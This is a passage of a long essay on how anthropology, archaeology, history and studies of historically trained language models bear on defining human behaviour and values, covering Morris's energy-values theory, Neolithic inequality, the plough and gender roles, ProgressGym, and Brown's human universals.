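Meneganzin and Currie accept most of this but would keep a revised concept. They reject "Rubicon expectations", the search for a single line that some groups had crossed and others hadn't, but think there was still a real transition to explain, from innovations that appeared and vanished to ones that people kept and built upon. In *The Fate of Behavioral Modernity*, Meneganzin (2025) adds that tidying up the concept, and possibly renaming it, would meet the main objections. This seems right if the concept is renamed, because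 the word "modernity" encourages readers to rank people. A phrase such as "stable cumulative culture" would instead describe something that societies have to different degrees.

Others have looked for a more neutral definition. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) defines behavioural modernity as the cultural traits that are unique to *Homo sapiens*, or much more developed in us than in Neanderthals and Denisovans. This avoids using Europe as the standard but makes the definition depend on what archaeologists know about two extinct populations. The philosopher Kim Sterelny suggested to Meneganzin and Currie that a group counts as behaviourally modern if its behaviour falls within the range of foragers whom ethnographers have described.

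Sterelny's definition is the better one, because the range of foragers it is based on includes people as different as Arctic seal hunters and Congo net hunters. But its standard still comes from one period. Ethnographers described foragers mostly in the last two centuries, after farmers had occupied much of the best land. If a Palaeolithic society organised itself in a way that no recent forager society does, the definition would exclude it.

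### Small equal bands or many kinds of society

The same difficulty affects the widely held belief that everyone before farming lived in small, mobile bands with few possessions and no chiefs. This belief draws heavily on studies of peoples such as the !Kung and the Hadza, who share meat widely and resist anyone who tries to give orders.

Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, argue against the "nomadic-egalitarian model", which holds that people in that period (about 129,000 to 11,700 years ago) lived in small, mobile, egalitarian groups. They propose a "diverse histories" model instead. They reviewed evidence on non-agricultural peoples from 34 regions and found many who lived in larger, more settled and less equal societies. For example, fishing peoples on the Pacific coast of North America had hereditary nobles and kept slaves. They also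 reviewed 27 Middle Stone Age sites in Africa and argued that such variety probably goes back to the start of the Late Pleistocene or earlier.

Sunghir, near the Russian city of Vladimir, is one of the best-known cases of possible inequality. About 34,000 years ago, mourners buried a man there with roughly 3,000 mammoth-ivory beads and two children with about 5,000 each. By one common estimate, each bead took an hour to make, so the children's beads would have taken about 10,000 hours. Children have had little time to earn such honours, so some archaeologists infer that these children inherited a high rank.

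That is a reasonable guess, but there are other possible explanations for the beads. One of the children had bowed thigh bones, and the community may have marked unusual deaths with unusual burials. Many people may also have contributed to the garments the beads came from. Ancient DNA has already overturned the excavators' assumption that the children were a boy and a girl. Both were male, and they weren't close relatives.

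Defenders of the nomadic-egalitarian model reply that the clearest cases of ranked foragers come from the last 12,000 years, when the climate was warmer and more stable. Large fishing villages may not have been possible earlier. This is hard to settle because the sea has risen by about 120 metres since the peak of the last ice age and has submerged many of the coasts where such villages might have stood. At accessible sites, heaps of shellfish remains suggest that people could have stayed for a while, but we can't tell from them whether anyone was in charge.

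A single way of life is harder to prove than diversity. Researchers would have to show that nearly all societies were alike for more than 100,000 years, across several continents and large swings of climate, whereas a modest number of exceptions is enough to show diversity. Singh and Glowacki therefore have the stronger case, although most people could still have lived in small, fairly equal bands. Nobody knows what proportion did. That uncertainty also weakens attempts to base a shared human nature on life in such bands, an approach that a later section examines.

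### Living foragers and the dispute over "Man the Hunter"

Archaeologists need comparisons with living foragers to suggest what a worn bone point or a ring of stones may have been for. But living foragers have their own histories. The Hadza, Mbuti and G//ana have traded with farmers and herders for as long as there are records. When ethnographers compiled the Mbuti inventory in the 1970s, travelling traders visited most camps and exchanged crops, iron and tobacco for forest goods, which led people to hunt more intensively. A researcher who took that amount of hunting as the Palaeolithic norm would be mistaking the effects of a recent market for ancient behaviour.

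A debate about women's hunting has brought these problems to a wider public. *The Myth of Man the Hunter* (Anderson, Chilczuk and colleagues, 2023) reviewed ethnographic reports on 63 foraging societies and found evidence that women hunted in 50 of them (79%). Newspapers reported that scientists had debunked the idea that men hunted while women gathered.

Venkataraman, Hoffman and colleagues replied in 2024 with *Female foragers sometimes hunt, yet gendered divisions of labor are real*, arguing that the selection of societies was biased and that the coding contained errors. The measure is also easy to misread. If women made 5% of the kills in every society, women would hunt in 100% of societies while men made 95% of the kills. The 79% is good evidence against the claim that women never hunt or can't, but it doesn't show how people usually divided the work.

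Archaeologists have a similar dispute. *Female hunters of the early Americas* (Haas, Watson and colleagues, 2020) describes a young woman buried in the Peruvian Andes about 9,000 years ago with a set of tools for hunting large animals. The team also reviewed other early American burials and identified 27 people with such tools, of whom 11 were female. They estimated that women made up 30 to 50% of big-game hunters in those populations.

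Inferring from the tools that the woman hunted is less secure than the inference about worn shells. The tools may have belonged to her, or mourners may have given her their own. However, archaeologists have long assumed, with little further thought, that a man buried with spear points was a hunter. If they want stronger evidence for women, they should also reconsider the evidence for men.

The name "Man the Hunter" has added to the confusion. In *The Meanings and Dividends of Man the Hunter* (2026), Venkataraman, Hagen and colleagues distinguish three meanings of it. The first is a popular mid-twentieth-century theory descended from Raymond Dart's claim that our ancestors were killer apes. The second is a 1966 conference in Chicago and the book that followed, where researchers reported, despite the title, that many foragers depended heavily on plants gathered by women. The third is the decades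 of fieldwork on how foragers adapt to their surroundings, much of which the conference inspired.

Venkataraman and colleagues argue that critics have blamed the conference and later fieldworkers for the popular killer-ape theory, which anthropologists were already rejecting in the 1950s. They are a party to the dispute, and several of them belong to the research tradition they defend. They leave a full assessment of how the sexual division of labour evolved to a future paper. Separating the three meanings is still useful, because evidence against the killer-ape theory may have no bearing on how Hadza women spend their days.

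Sarah Lacy and Cara Ocobock, who criticise "Man the Hunter", warned in 2023 against assuming that Palaeolithic people divided labour as recent foragers do without independent evidence. This point doesn't depend on the disputed numbers. Whether women hunt in a present-day society doesn't show whether women hunted 40,000 years ago.

### Farming and the size of houses

The term "Neolithic" has a similar history to "behavioural modernity". In 1936 the archaeologist Gordon Childe described a "Neolithic Revolution" in Western Asia, and many scholars then applied his account to almost the whole world. Renfrew objects that there was no single Neolithic revolution, because each region had its own history. In Australia, for example, people kept foraging while their cultures grew more complex in other ways.

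Genes explain little of this divergence. Renfrew argues that a child born 60,000 years ago would have had much the same innate capacities as one born today. If he is right, the same kind of child could grow up to behave like a forager, a farmer or an accountant, depending on where and when it was born, and none of the three is the natural version of human behaviour.

The Neolithic does let researchers measure social differences that are nearly invisible in earlier periods, because farmers built houses that last. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when all houses are the same size, towards 1, when one house has nearly all the space. For n houses with floor areas x and an average area x̄,

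G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the differences in size between every pair of houses, counting each pair twice. In a hamlet with three houses of 40 square metres and one of 120, the average is 60 and the differences add up to 480. Dividing 480 by 2 × 16 × 60 gives a Gini of 0.25.

*Greater post-Neolithic wealth disparities in Eurasia than in North America and Mesoamerica* (Kohler, Smith and colleagues, 2017) applied this measure to some sixty societies. The typical figure was about 0.17 for foragers, 0.27 for small-scale farmers and 0.35 for larger agricultural societies.

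In 2025, Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues published a much larger study, *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies*, in the journal PNAS. It used more than 47,000 dwellings from over 1,100 sites, spanning more than 10,000 years. Lasting inequality typically appeared more than a thousand years after people began to grow crops. It tended to arise where land was scarcer than labour and where small settlements had become subordinate to larger ones. Settlements outside such hierarchies often stayed fairly equal long after farming began there.

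If planting crops had been enough to make people unequal, inequality should have followed much sooner than a thousand years, or about forty generations, later. In a companion paper, *Assessing grand narratives of economic inequality across time*, Feinman and colleagues emphasised how much even societies of similar size differed, and argued that how people governed themselves could limit inequality. A typical "Neolithic level of inequality" would therefore be an average over villages that had little in common.

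House size is an imperfect guide to wealth. A big house may belong to a big family, and a rich herder may own hundreds of animals but live in a small hut. House size also doesn't measure inequality within a household, between husband and wife or between owner and slave, or show whether the people in small houses thought the arrangement fair. The historian Ian Morris argues that farmers came to approve of hierarchy because their way of life depended on it, but floor plans alone can't confirm this theory, which the next section discusses.

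### Kinship at Çatalhöyük

Çatalhöyük, a large Neolithic settlement in central Turkey, gives a closer view of family life. People lived there from about 7100 to 5950 BCE and buried many of their dead beneath the floors of their houses. In *Female lineages and changing kinship patterns in Neolithic Çatalhöyük*, Yüncü, Doğu and colleagues (2025) analysed the genomes of 131 of these people from 35 houses. The researchers used DNA that passes only from mother to child to compare links through women with links through men.

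Kinship rules, or at least habits, changed over time within a single town. In the early centuries, people buried under the same floor were often close relatives, linked mainly through mothers. Researchers estimated that daughters stayed connected to their childhood house 70 to 100% of the time, while sons more often moved away as adults. Later, people buried in the same house were less often genetic relatives, perhaps because families fostered or adopted children.

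Customs about who left home also differed between Neolithic farming communities. *Extensive pedigrees reveal the social organization of a Neolithic community* (Rivollat, Rohrlach et al., 2023) reconstructs a family tree of 64 people over seven generations from a cemetery at Gurgy in France, in use about a thousand years after people left Çatalhöyük's main mound. Descent at Gurgy ran through men. Sons stayed, and most of the women who had children with them had come from elsewhere, nearly the opposite of the arrangement at Çatalhöyük.

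DNA gives firm evidence of who was related to whom, but not of what people meant by "family". A child who grew up in a house with people who weren't genetic relatives may have been a full member of the family, a servant or a captive. A grave may not show where someone lived either, since people can choose to bury someone in a house where that person never lived.

The limits of archaeological evidence are clearest where the findings seem most suggestive. In the 1960s James Mellaart, who first excavated Çatalhöyük, interpreted its female figurines as evidence that people worshipped a mother goddess. Later excavators found that many of the figurines depict animals or people of no obvious sex. The new study reports that girls received about five times as many grave goods as boys. This does not establish that the town valued daughters more highly than sons, because mourners may give gifts out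 of love, duty or fear of the dead, and a society can trace descent through women while men make most of the decisions.

Archaeologists can greatly widen the range of known human behaviour without learning much about which parts of it people endorsed, because they cannot question the people they study, and those who disagreed with a custom usually took part in it anyway. At Çatalhöyük, for example, they have good evidence that a young woman usually stayed close to her mother's house and that her husband moved, but they cannot find out whether she could have refused to marry him.

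## How values changed from foraging to farming to industry

We can't question people who died thousands of years ago, but we might be able to predict what they valued from how they lived. The best-known theory of this kind comes from the historian Ian Morris, who argues in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) that people's values depend on how their society gets its energy, whether from wild plants and animals, from farming, or from coal, gas and oil. If he is right, a policy that calls one set of values "human" is describing the values that suit one energy source.

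Morris traces the idea to his first dig in Greece, in 1982. An old man, Mr George, rode past on a donkey while his wife walked beside him, bent under a heavy sack. A student asked why she wasn't riding, and Mr George replied that she didn't have a donkey. Morris was shocked, but Mr George seemed to find the question simple-minded. Morris wants to know what caused the arrangement and why it surprised him, whereas many anthropologists would ask what it meant to the villagers.

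### Morris's argument

The first of the argument's three steps is that each source of energy limits how people can organise themselves. Wild food is thinly spread, so foragers mostly live in small groups. Farming supports far more people in one place but needs a large workforce and a complex division of labour. Fossil fuels support huge societies in which most people no longer work the land.

Second, societies compete, and those whose organisation suits their energy source tend to grow, conquer their neighbours or outlast them. A farming society could try to do without landlords and kings, but Morris thinks it would usually lose out to one that had them.

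Third, people adopt the values that work in the society around them. Someone who refuses to take orders may do well in a foraging band but badly on a large estate. Over many generations, these choices make some attitudes common and others rare, which Morris summarises as "each age gets the thought it needs".

He tests the theory on attitudes to political hierarchy, wealth inequality, gender hierarchy and violence. His ratings are roughly as follows:

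| Attitude towards | Foragers | Farmers | Fossil-fuel users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political hierarchy | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Wealth inequality | Bad | Good | Middling |
| Gender hierarchy | Middling | Good | Bad |
| Violence | Middling | Middling to bad | Bad |

A "middling" rating for violence means that foragers accept it as a way to settle certain conflicts, according to a summary of the book from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Ranalli (2016) points out in *Fueling Value Change* that tolerance of violence falls as societies capture more energy, whereas tolerance of hierarchy rises with farming and then declines. Morris's three stages therefore do not describe steady progress towards equality.

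He concludes that philosophers who look for a single perfect system of values are wasting their time, and that the values we hold dearest will probably stop being useful fairly soon, when people move beyond fossil fuels.

Most of the evidence in the first column comes from recent foragers, which raises the problems described in the previous section. David Graeber and David Wengrow, in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), criticise Morris for describing forager life in modern economic terms. Morris once estimated a Palaeolithic forager's income at $1.10 a day in 1990 prices. That figure can't include the childcare, medicine and protection that foragers gave one another without payment. Their objection doesn't refute the ratings in the table, but it shows how easily a measure meant for all periods can come to reflect the standards of one.

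### Athens, Cuba and Kenya

Morris published his critics' replies in the same book. Pitetti (2017), in a review of *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, describes two that concern differences within each type of society. Richard Seaford, a scholar of ancient Greece, argued that classical Athens was too important an exception to treat as a minor qualification. Athens had a farming economy, but its male citizens governed themselves and prized their political equality. They also kept slaves and excluded women from politics, so Athens fits one row of the farming column badly and the others quite well. Jonathan Spence, a historian of China, complained that Morris's account had "a certain blandness" and gave little sense of what life in any of these societies was like.

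Morris replied that his categories are ideal types, which sacrifice some realism for clarity. He also accepted the charge of reductionism, arguing that all scholarship simplifies and the only question is how much a problem requires.

That defence is fair for a theory about broad trends. It works less well for describing what farmers valued, because an average can hide the disagreement that matters most. Morris puts "pretty much everyone" from the ten thousand years before 1800 in the farming category, so it covers most of the people who have ever lived.

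In a review essay on the book, *The Evolution of Value Systems* (Bisin, 2017), the economist Alberto Bisin illustrates the differences within farming with a classic study of Cuba by Fernando Ortiz. The study contrasted the authoritarian culture of sugar plantations with the more liberal culture of tobacco farms. Both groups farmed on the same island, but sugar planters used slave labour. Relations between owners and workers, as well as the source of energy, shaped the culture.

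The findings on house sizes also raise a problem of timing, because lasting inequality typically came long after farming began. Morris could answer that hierarchy is useful only once farming supports dense populations. That is plausible, but it would mean that the switch from wild to farmed food did not change values by itself.

As a student in Kenya, Morris wanted to avoid behaving like a colonial anthropologist with a staff of underpaid servants, but he couldn't manage alone and hired local women to cook and fetch water. He took this as a sign that he had entered a farming society, where hierarchy made sense. Pitetti also objects to this reading, arguing that Kenya and England belong to the same age because industrial economies depend on resources from poorer countries. On this view, Morris's English values had always been compatible with people elsewhere working for him on low pay, and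 in Kenya he could see them doing it.

This objection matters if "fossil-fuel values" are treated as the values of everyone alive today. A Kenyan farmer with a mobile phone lives in the same period as a London office worker. Anyone who uses a theory to assign her to an earlier stage of history gives her views less weight without asking what they are.

### Whether energy is the cause

Bisin's main criticism concerns Morris's evidence of cause. He summarises Morris's theory as the claim that the way people produce things determines their institutions, which in turn determine their values. As part of his evidence, Morris compared present-day countries by plotting the share of each economy outside agriculture against the country's score on a World Values Survey scale, which runs from "traditional" to "secular-rational" attitudes to religion, family and authority. Countries with a smaller share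 of agriculture tended to be less traditional, but the economic measure left about three quarters of the variation in scores unexplained (R² = 0.24).

The pattern of scores is also a problem for the theory. A few countries where agriculture still made up more than a fifth of the economy had traditional scores, but scores among the industrialised countries ranged widely. Bisin concludes that industry may help produce secular values but is far from sufficient. The survey doesn't sample forager societies, so the comparison can't test the first of Morris's two transitions, from foraging to farming.

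Causation could also run the other way. Many economists think that institutions such as broad property rights and limits on rulers' power helped some countries to industrialise. If so, values and institutions partly caused the change in energy use. Bisin thinks the two usually develop together. For example, habits of saving and enterprise may have helped to produce more open institutions in England, which then rewarded people who saved and took risks.

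His point about competition is even more damaging to the idea that each age has one suitable set of values. In the mathematical theory of social norms, people often do best by following whatever rule most others follow, and several different rules can be stable. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, provided everyone drives on the same side. Two farming villages could therefore settle on different marriage customs without competition forcing either to change. A stable rule can also be bad for nearly everyone who lives under it.

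Bisin has few doubts about Morris's claim that hierarchy and religious belief suited farming villages, and he thinks economists undervalue historical narratives like Morris's. But he thinks Morris lacks evidence that farming came first and the hierarchy followed.

### The plough and women's work

Economists have used better data to test a narrower link between subsistence and values. In 1970 Ester Boserup suggested that the plough had shaped gender roles. Where farmers dig with hoes, women can do much of the work. Ploughing needs more upper-body strength and is harder to combine with looking after small children, so men took over the fields and women worked more in the home. Beliefs about women's proper place could then have outlasted plough farming.

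Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn tested this in *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013). They used the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a database of more than 1,200 societies, to find out which groups traditionally ploughed. They then estimated what share of each country's population descends from those groups, based on the languages people speak today. Finally, they compared women's employment across countries, allowing for differences in income, climate and several features of the ancestral societies.

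The share of women in the labour force was about 15 percentage points lower in a country where everyone descended from plough users than in a country where nobody did. This is a large difference, since the average across countries was around 50%. People with plough-using ancestors were also more likely to agree that men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce.

Perhaps societies that already restricted women were quicker to adopt the plough. To check, the economists looked at where different crops can grow. Ploughing helps more with wheat, barley and rye than with sorghum, millet or root crops, and soil and climate determine which of these will grow, regardless of people's views about women. Places suited to the plough crops still had fewer women in paid work. The team also studied children of immigrants in Europe and the United States, who grow up under the same laws and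 in the same economy as their neighbours. Women whose parents came from countries with a history of ploughing were less likely to work outside the home.

Later researchers have questioned how much of this is due to the plough. Casper Worm Hansen, Peter Jensen and Christian Skovsgaard (2015) found that societies with a longer history of agriculture have less equal gender roles today, and suggested that cereal farming in general may be responsible. Land that suits wheat may also have affected women's lives in other ways, such as through early states or particular religions. Morgan Kelly (2019) raised a statistical problem with studies that trace present-day differences to the distant past. Neighbouring countries share climates, faiths and histories, so fifty countries may provide far fewer than fifty independent tests, and ordinary methods then make a link look more certain than it is. Bisin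 lists the plough among cases where culture and institutions developed together.

The evidence from immigrants' children is the hardest to explain in other ways, and it supports the general idea that how people got their food can influence what their descendants believe. A commenter on LessWrong's review of *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* takes such findings as support for Morris, arguing that if two kinds of farming could produce different gender norms, the larger step from farming to industry should matter even more.

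But the study also counts against him in two ways. First, his scheme puts hoe farmers and plough farmers in the same type, yet they apparently passed on different beliefs. Second, people do not always get the thought their age needs, since an accountant in an industrial city may still hold a belief that suited wheat farming in an earlier age.

### What people value and what is valuable

Even a complete explanation of why people hold a belief would not settle whether the belief is right. The plough may explain why many people think men deserve scarce jobs more than women do, but that explanation gives a woman looking for work no reason to agree. In her reply to Morris, *Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self* (2015), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguished what people in a society value from what is really valuable.

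The distinction is hard to avoid for people who follow a custom themselves. Suppose the parents in the marriage example learn from Morris that families come to control marriage when their living depends on inherited land. They might decide that the custom has lost its point, since the family now lives on wages. Or they might conclude that it was never only about land, and that parents often judge character better than a person in love does. Either way, they are asking whether the custom is good, and the history of its causes is only one thing they would consider.

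Morris's theory leaves little room for their question, because it treats values as adaptations that help groups survive. This makes it hard to say what was wrong with slavery in a society that prospered from it. Seaford objected that if values simply fit the existing order, it is unclear how people ever use them to overturn it. He also suspected that a theory in which competition and efficiency drive all change reflects the outlook of modern capitalism. According to Pitetti, Morris dismissed this last charge and argued that "common sense", meaning the ability to learn from experience, has more influence than ideology.

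Korsgaard's distinction is sound, and AI developers need it as much as historians do. But it doesn't prove that anyone can identify what is really valuable without relying on the assumptions of their own time. Morris's history is a good reason for caution, because many thoughtful people in farming societies believed that hierarchy was right as well as customary, and they were as confident about it as we are about equality.

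### What written sources add and leave out

Written sources can show what some people in the past approved of and how they argued for it, which pots, house floors and bones can't. The laws of Hammurabi, king of Babylon in the eighteenth century BCE, set the penalty for blinding someone according to the victim's rank. A free man who blinded his equal was to lose his own eye. If he blinded a commoner, he owed a fixed weight of silver, and if he blinded another man's slave, he owed half the slave's price.

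Palaeolithic foragers and the first farmers left no written statements, because writing appeared thousands of years after farming. Most written accounts of later foragers come from outsiders such as missionaries, officials and anthropologists. The first column of Morris's table and the early part of the second are therefore based on inference, while the third is based on surveys in which people answered for themselves.

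For most of recorded history, few people were literate. By a common estimate, about one adult in eight could read and write as late as 1820. Kings issued laws, priests copied scriptures and landowners kept accounts of what their tenants owed. These people had reasons to describe hierarchy as natural, and their records would give that impression whether or not the people below them agreed.

During the English revolt of 1381, the priest John Ball is said to have preached on a rhyme: "When Adam delved and Eve span, who was then the gentleman?" Ball's listeners lived by farming, and many evidently did not think lords were a good thing. Morris's view that farmers accepted hierarchy still holds in a weaker form, because the rebels also declared their loyalty to the king. But we know about the sermon largely by chance, because a hostile monk, Thomas Walsingham, recorded it. Without his account,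 historians would have one less reason to doubt that peasants accepted their place.

Historians deal with bias in written sources by considering the writers' interests and by comparing chronicles with court records, wills and letters. A language model trained on the same texts has no built-in method for doing this.

### ProgressGym's models of nine centuries

Some researchers have nonetheless tried to recover past values by training language models on old texts. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) want AI systems to learn how moral views change, so that they don't entrench today's moral mistakes, a danger known as value lock-in. They used 38 gigabytes of text dated from 1221 to 2022 to train 18 models, a smaller and a larger one for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. Each model stands in for the people of its century. The team uses about 5,000 questions to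 measure each model's values on 19 scales, such as loyalty, fairness and respect for authority.

ProgressGym sets an AI system three tasks:

- **Follow.** The system sees the preferences of one century after another and must keep up with them.
- **Predict.** It must come close to the values of later centuries that it hasn't yet seen.
- **Coevolve.** The system and the simulated humans influence each other, and the score depends on whether the humans still develop as they did in the historical sequence.

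One approach simply retrains the system on each new century's preferences. Another extends the trend. In its simplest version, if ω₁ is the last century's preference on some question and ω₂ is the current one, the forecast for the next century is

ω₃ = 2ω₂ − ω₁

Suppose the eighteenth-century model ranks "a daughter should accept her father's choice of husband" above "she may refuse", scored −1, and the nineteenth-century model ranks them the other way round, scored +1. The forecast for the twentieth century is 2 × 1 − (−1) = 3, a strong preference for letting her refuse.

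This straight-line method did worse than simple copying in most of the comparisons. Copying scored best on the first two tasks, with 7.0 out of 8 for following and 31.7 out of 45 for predicting. A more elaborate forecast that allows trends to bend came narrowly first on the third, with 39.0 out of 45 against 38.6. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and concede that the models have limited ability to reflect historical trends in values.

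How the team built the models probably explains much of that. They started with Llama 3, a modern Meta model already trained on much of the internet, and trained it further on old texts. Another modern model had cleaned those texts and translated them into present-day English. Nearly all of them were in English to begin with, although educated people in thirteenth-century England wrote mostly in Latin or French. The paper dates one sample to 1269 and labels it as English, but it is an allegory about Francis of Assisi originally written in Latin.

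The models' answers sometimes sound modern. When the team asked the thirteenth-century model about God and the king, part of its answer was that "in many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God". A medieval cleric would be more likely to say that God appoints kings, without the detached tone of a modern encyclopedia. Qiu and colleagues also found that the models' scores on basic moral concerns were similar across all nine centuries, and suggested that some aspects of morality have been stable. That may be true, but a simpler explanation could be that all nine models began as copies of the same modern model.

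On the second and third tasks, a system scores higher as it approaches the values of later centuries. This scoring treats later values as better, although the team says it makes no assumption about which direction is progress. If the team could run the same test on the transition from foraging to farming, and if Morris is right about that period, a system would score well by coming to approve of kings, rich landlords and husbands' authority over their wives.

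### A model that stops at 1930

Other researchers avoid modern contamination by training a model only on old text. Talkie, one of the largest such models, has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English published before 1930. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) used it to study how people today imagine the past. Many people believe that morals have declined, although surveys over several decades show little sign of a decline.

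The team registered its plan in advance and recruited 240 adults in the United States and Britain. About half of them talked to Talkie and the rest to a current model, GPT-5.5. Participants also guessed how their model would judge certain situations and why. One situation, adapted from a 1936 opinion poll, was a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could already support the household. Before and after, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much people today and people a hundred years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good.

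Participants who talked to Talkie lowered their rating of people a hundred years ago from 5.49 to 4.66, and their belief in moral decline disappeared on average. In the other group, the rating fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. The gap between ratings of past and present people narrowed by 0.79 points more in the Talkie group, a medium-sized effect (Cohen's d of 0.56). Ratings of people today did not change significantly in either group, so the gap narrowed because participants came to think worse of people in the past.

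The experiment is good evidence that such a conversation can change people's picture of history, at least for a few minutes, but it can't show that the new picture is more accurate. Yakura and colleagues warn against treating the model as a person from 1930, because the surviving texts over-represent literate people with access to publishers. The two models also differed in size, style and ability, and participants knew which kind they were talking to.

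The questions participants asked also complicate the result. Those in the Talkie group often asked about women's rights, race and homosexuality, where they expected to disagree with it. They may have concluded that people in 1930 cared less about kindness. But many people at the time could have valued kindness just as much and applied it to fewer people, which is a different failing. Treating the two as the same means judging the past by today's idea of whom kindness should cover, so the experiment may have replaced one presentist mistake with another.

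### Presentist errors in current models

Most people who ask an AI system about the past will use an ordinary current model, perhaps telling it to answer as someone from another century. But Ted Underwood, Laura Nelson and Matthew Wilkens found in 2025 that neither such instructions nor light retraining convincingly reproduced the prose of an earlier period. They suggested that researchers may have to train models on period texts from the start.

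Errors about past values are hard to measure because nobody has the correct answers, but errors about historical weather are easier to measure. In *Who Warmed the Archives?*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) gave six current models 702 quotations from German sources, written between 1500 and 2000, and asked how cold or warm the month each one described had been. Experts had already scored each month from −3 to +3 against what was usual for the place.

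All six models tended to judge months in the earlier centuries too cold and months in the early twentieth century too warm. On a seven-point scale, the drift ranged from 0.13 points per century for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini's drift adds up to about 1.7 points over five centuries. Creanga and Dinu retested four of the models with explicit dates removed from the quotations and found little difference. They infer that the models apply present-day assumptions to the past.

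That explanation is possible, but it doesn't fit the pattern well. A model that treated every century as like today should also judge the sixteenth century too warm. The models may instead have recognised old texts by their spelling, which the researchers kept, and relied on a general assumption that the past was colder. Weather words may also have changed meaning over five centuries. The date explains only about 1 to 5% of the variation in the models' errors, and Claude's answers were slightly too cold overall.

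The study's finding about accuracy is more worrying for anyone who wants to recover past values. Gemini's scores and those from a simple word-counting method each had a correlation of 0.32 with the experts' scores, but Gemini's average error was nearly twice as large, at 1.72 points against 0.90. A researcher who checked only the correlation would have missed the larger error. Experts can calibrate old descriptions of weather against thermometer readings from later periods, but they have no comparable measurements of how much a sixteenth-century farmer valued obedience.

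Models can also give outdated accounts of the distant past. Matthew Magnani of the University of Maine and Jon Clindaniel of the University of Chicago tested this with Neanderthals in a study published in *Advances in Archaeological Practice*. They gave four prompts about Neanderthal life to an image generator, DALL-E 3, and to a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5, running each prompt 100 times. They then compared the results with scholarly literature from different decades.

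About half of ChatGPT's descriptions did not match current knowledge. Its text was closest to scholarship from the 1960s, and the images to scholarship from the late 1980s and early 1990s. Many pictures showed stooped, hairy figures, a depiction archaeologists abandoned long ago, and some scenes included things from much later periods, such as ladders, thatched roofs, glass or metal.

Magnani and Clindaniel suggest that copyright is part of the reason, since much twentieth-century research is behind paywalls and developers can't easily use it. Both systems are now several generations old, and a current model that can search recent papers would probably make fewer of these mistakes. Better access would help least with Neanderthal values, because archaeologists have published far more about what Neanderthals ate and made than about what they thought was right.

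## Behaviour reported in every known society

Historians know most about people who could write. Anthropologists have learned about many of the others by living with them, and have described well over a thousand societies this way. If a behaviour occurred in all of them, a definition of "human behaviour" based on it would not favour any one society. Researchers have therefore compiled catalogues of human universals, which are features of behaviour, mind or society that seem to occur in every known society.

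### From field notes to a catalogue

A catalogue of behaviour found in every known society starts with accounts by ethnographers, who typically spend a year or more in a community, learn the language and write down what people do and how they explain it. The Human Relations Area Files (HRAF), an archive based at Yale University, holds thousands of these accounts. Indexers label each paragraph by subject, so a researcher can find the paragraphs on ethics among the Maasai or the Highland Scots without reading whole books. The researcher then codes each paragraph, using written rules to decide whether it describes a given behaviour.

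Neighbouring societies often share ancestors or borrow from each other, so they can't always be counted as independent evidence. If ten of them avoid pork because they all adopted the same religion, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in the 1880s. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) reduced the problem by using HRAF's random sample of 60 societies, spread over six regions of the world. To qualify, a society needed at least 1,200 pages of reliable material and a trained ethnographer who had stayed for more than a year and could work in the language. These rules make the reports more trustworthy, but they exclude peoples outsiders wrote little about.

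Coded archives have other biases. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religious belief in 15 cultures, lists unrepresentative samples, outdated coding schemes and systematically missing data. Missing data can determine a result. Whitehouse and others retracted a 2019 paper on the history of moralising gods after critics showed that the analysis had treated missing records as evidence that people did not believe in such gods.

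### Absolute, near, conditional and statistical universals

The anthropologist Donald Brown compiled the best-known catalogue. Brown (2004), in *Human universals, human nature & human culture*, distinguishes several kinds of universal, including these four:

- An absolute universal occurs among all peoples known to ethnography and history. Brown's examples include tools, myths, gossip and a division of labour.
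- A near universal has a few known or suspected exceptions. Most peoples have kept dogs and known how to make fire, but there are good reports of a few who had no dogs, or who used fire without being able to start one.
- A conditional universal holds only if some condition is met. Not every culture prefers one hand to the other, but those that do prefer the right.
- A statistical universal turns up in unrelated societies more often than chance would predict. In many unrelated languages, the word for the pupil of the eye means a little person, probably because people see a tiny reflection of themselves there.

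Even an absolute universal is only a claim about known societies. Brown acknowledges that nobody can examine them all and that most of the sampling has not been rigorous.

Brown also uses anthropologists' distinction between etic features, which an observer can record, and emic features, which the people themselves also recognise. For example, every people has a language with grammar, but not every people has the idea of grammar. Brown thinks emic universals are probably much rarer than etic ones. Values have to be emic, because people can't hold something to be good without some idea of it. Many behaviours could therefore be universal even if few values are.

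### Brown's "Universal People"

Brown once shared his profession's doubts about universals. In a retrospective essay, *Human Universals (1991)*, Brown (2017) recalls losing a bet to a colleague who claimed that some sex differences in sexual behaviour occur everywhere. Researchers had also disproved several famous claimed exceptions to universals by then. For example, Benjamin Lee Whorf had claimed that the Hopi of Arizona lacked a sense of time, but Ekkehart Malotki refuted him in 1983 after doing his own fieldwork.

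Brown's book *Human Universals* came out in 1991. Its most influential chapter presented the list as an ethnography of an imaginary tribe, the "Universal People". The psychologist Steven Pinker reprinted a version in 2002, in which Brown (2002), in *Human Universals*, includes items as general as "beliefs, false". The entries differ greatly in how much they would tell a chatbot advising the woman whose parents have found her a husband:

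| Level | Examples from Brown | What the chatbot would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Features of thought and speech | Abstraction, antonyms, false beliefs | Nothing about marriage |
| Institutions | Marriage, family, property, rules | That her society has marriage and rules about it |
| Usual patterns | Women do most of the childcare and are on average younger than their mates | What is common, but not whether it is good |
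| Particular skills | Cooking with fire | Nothing about marriage |

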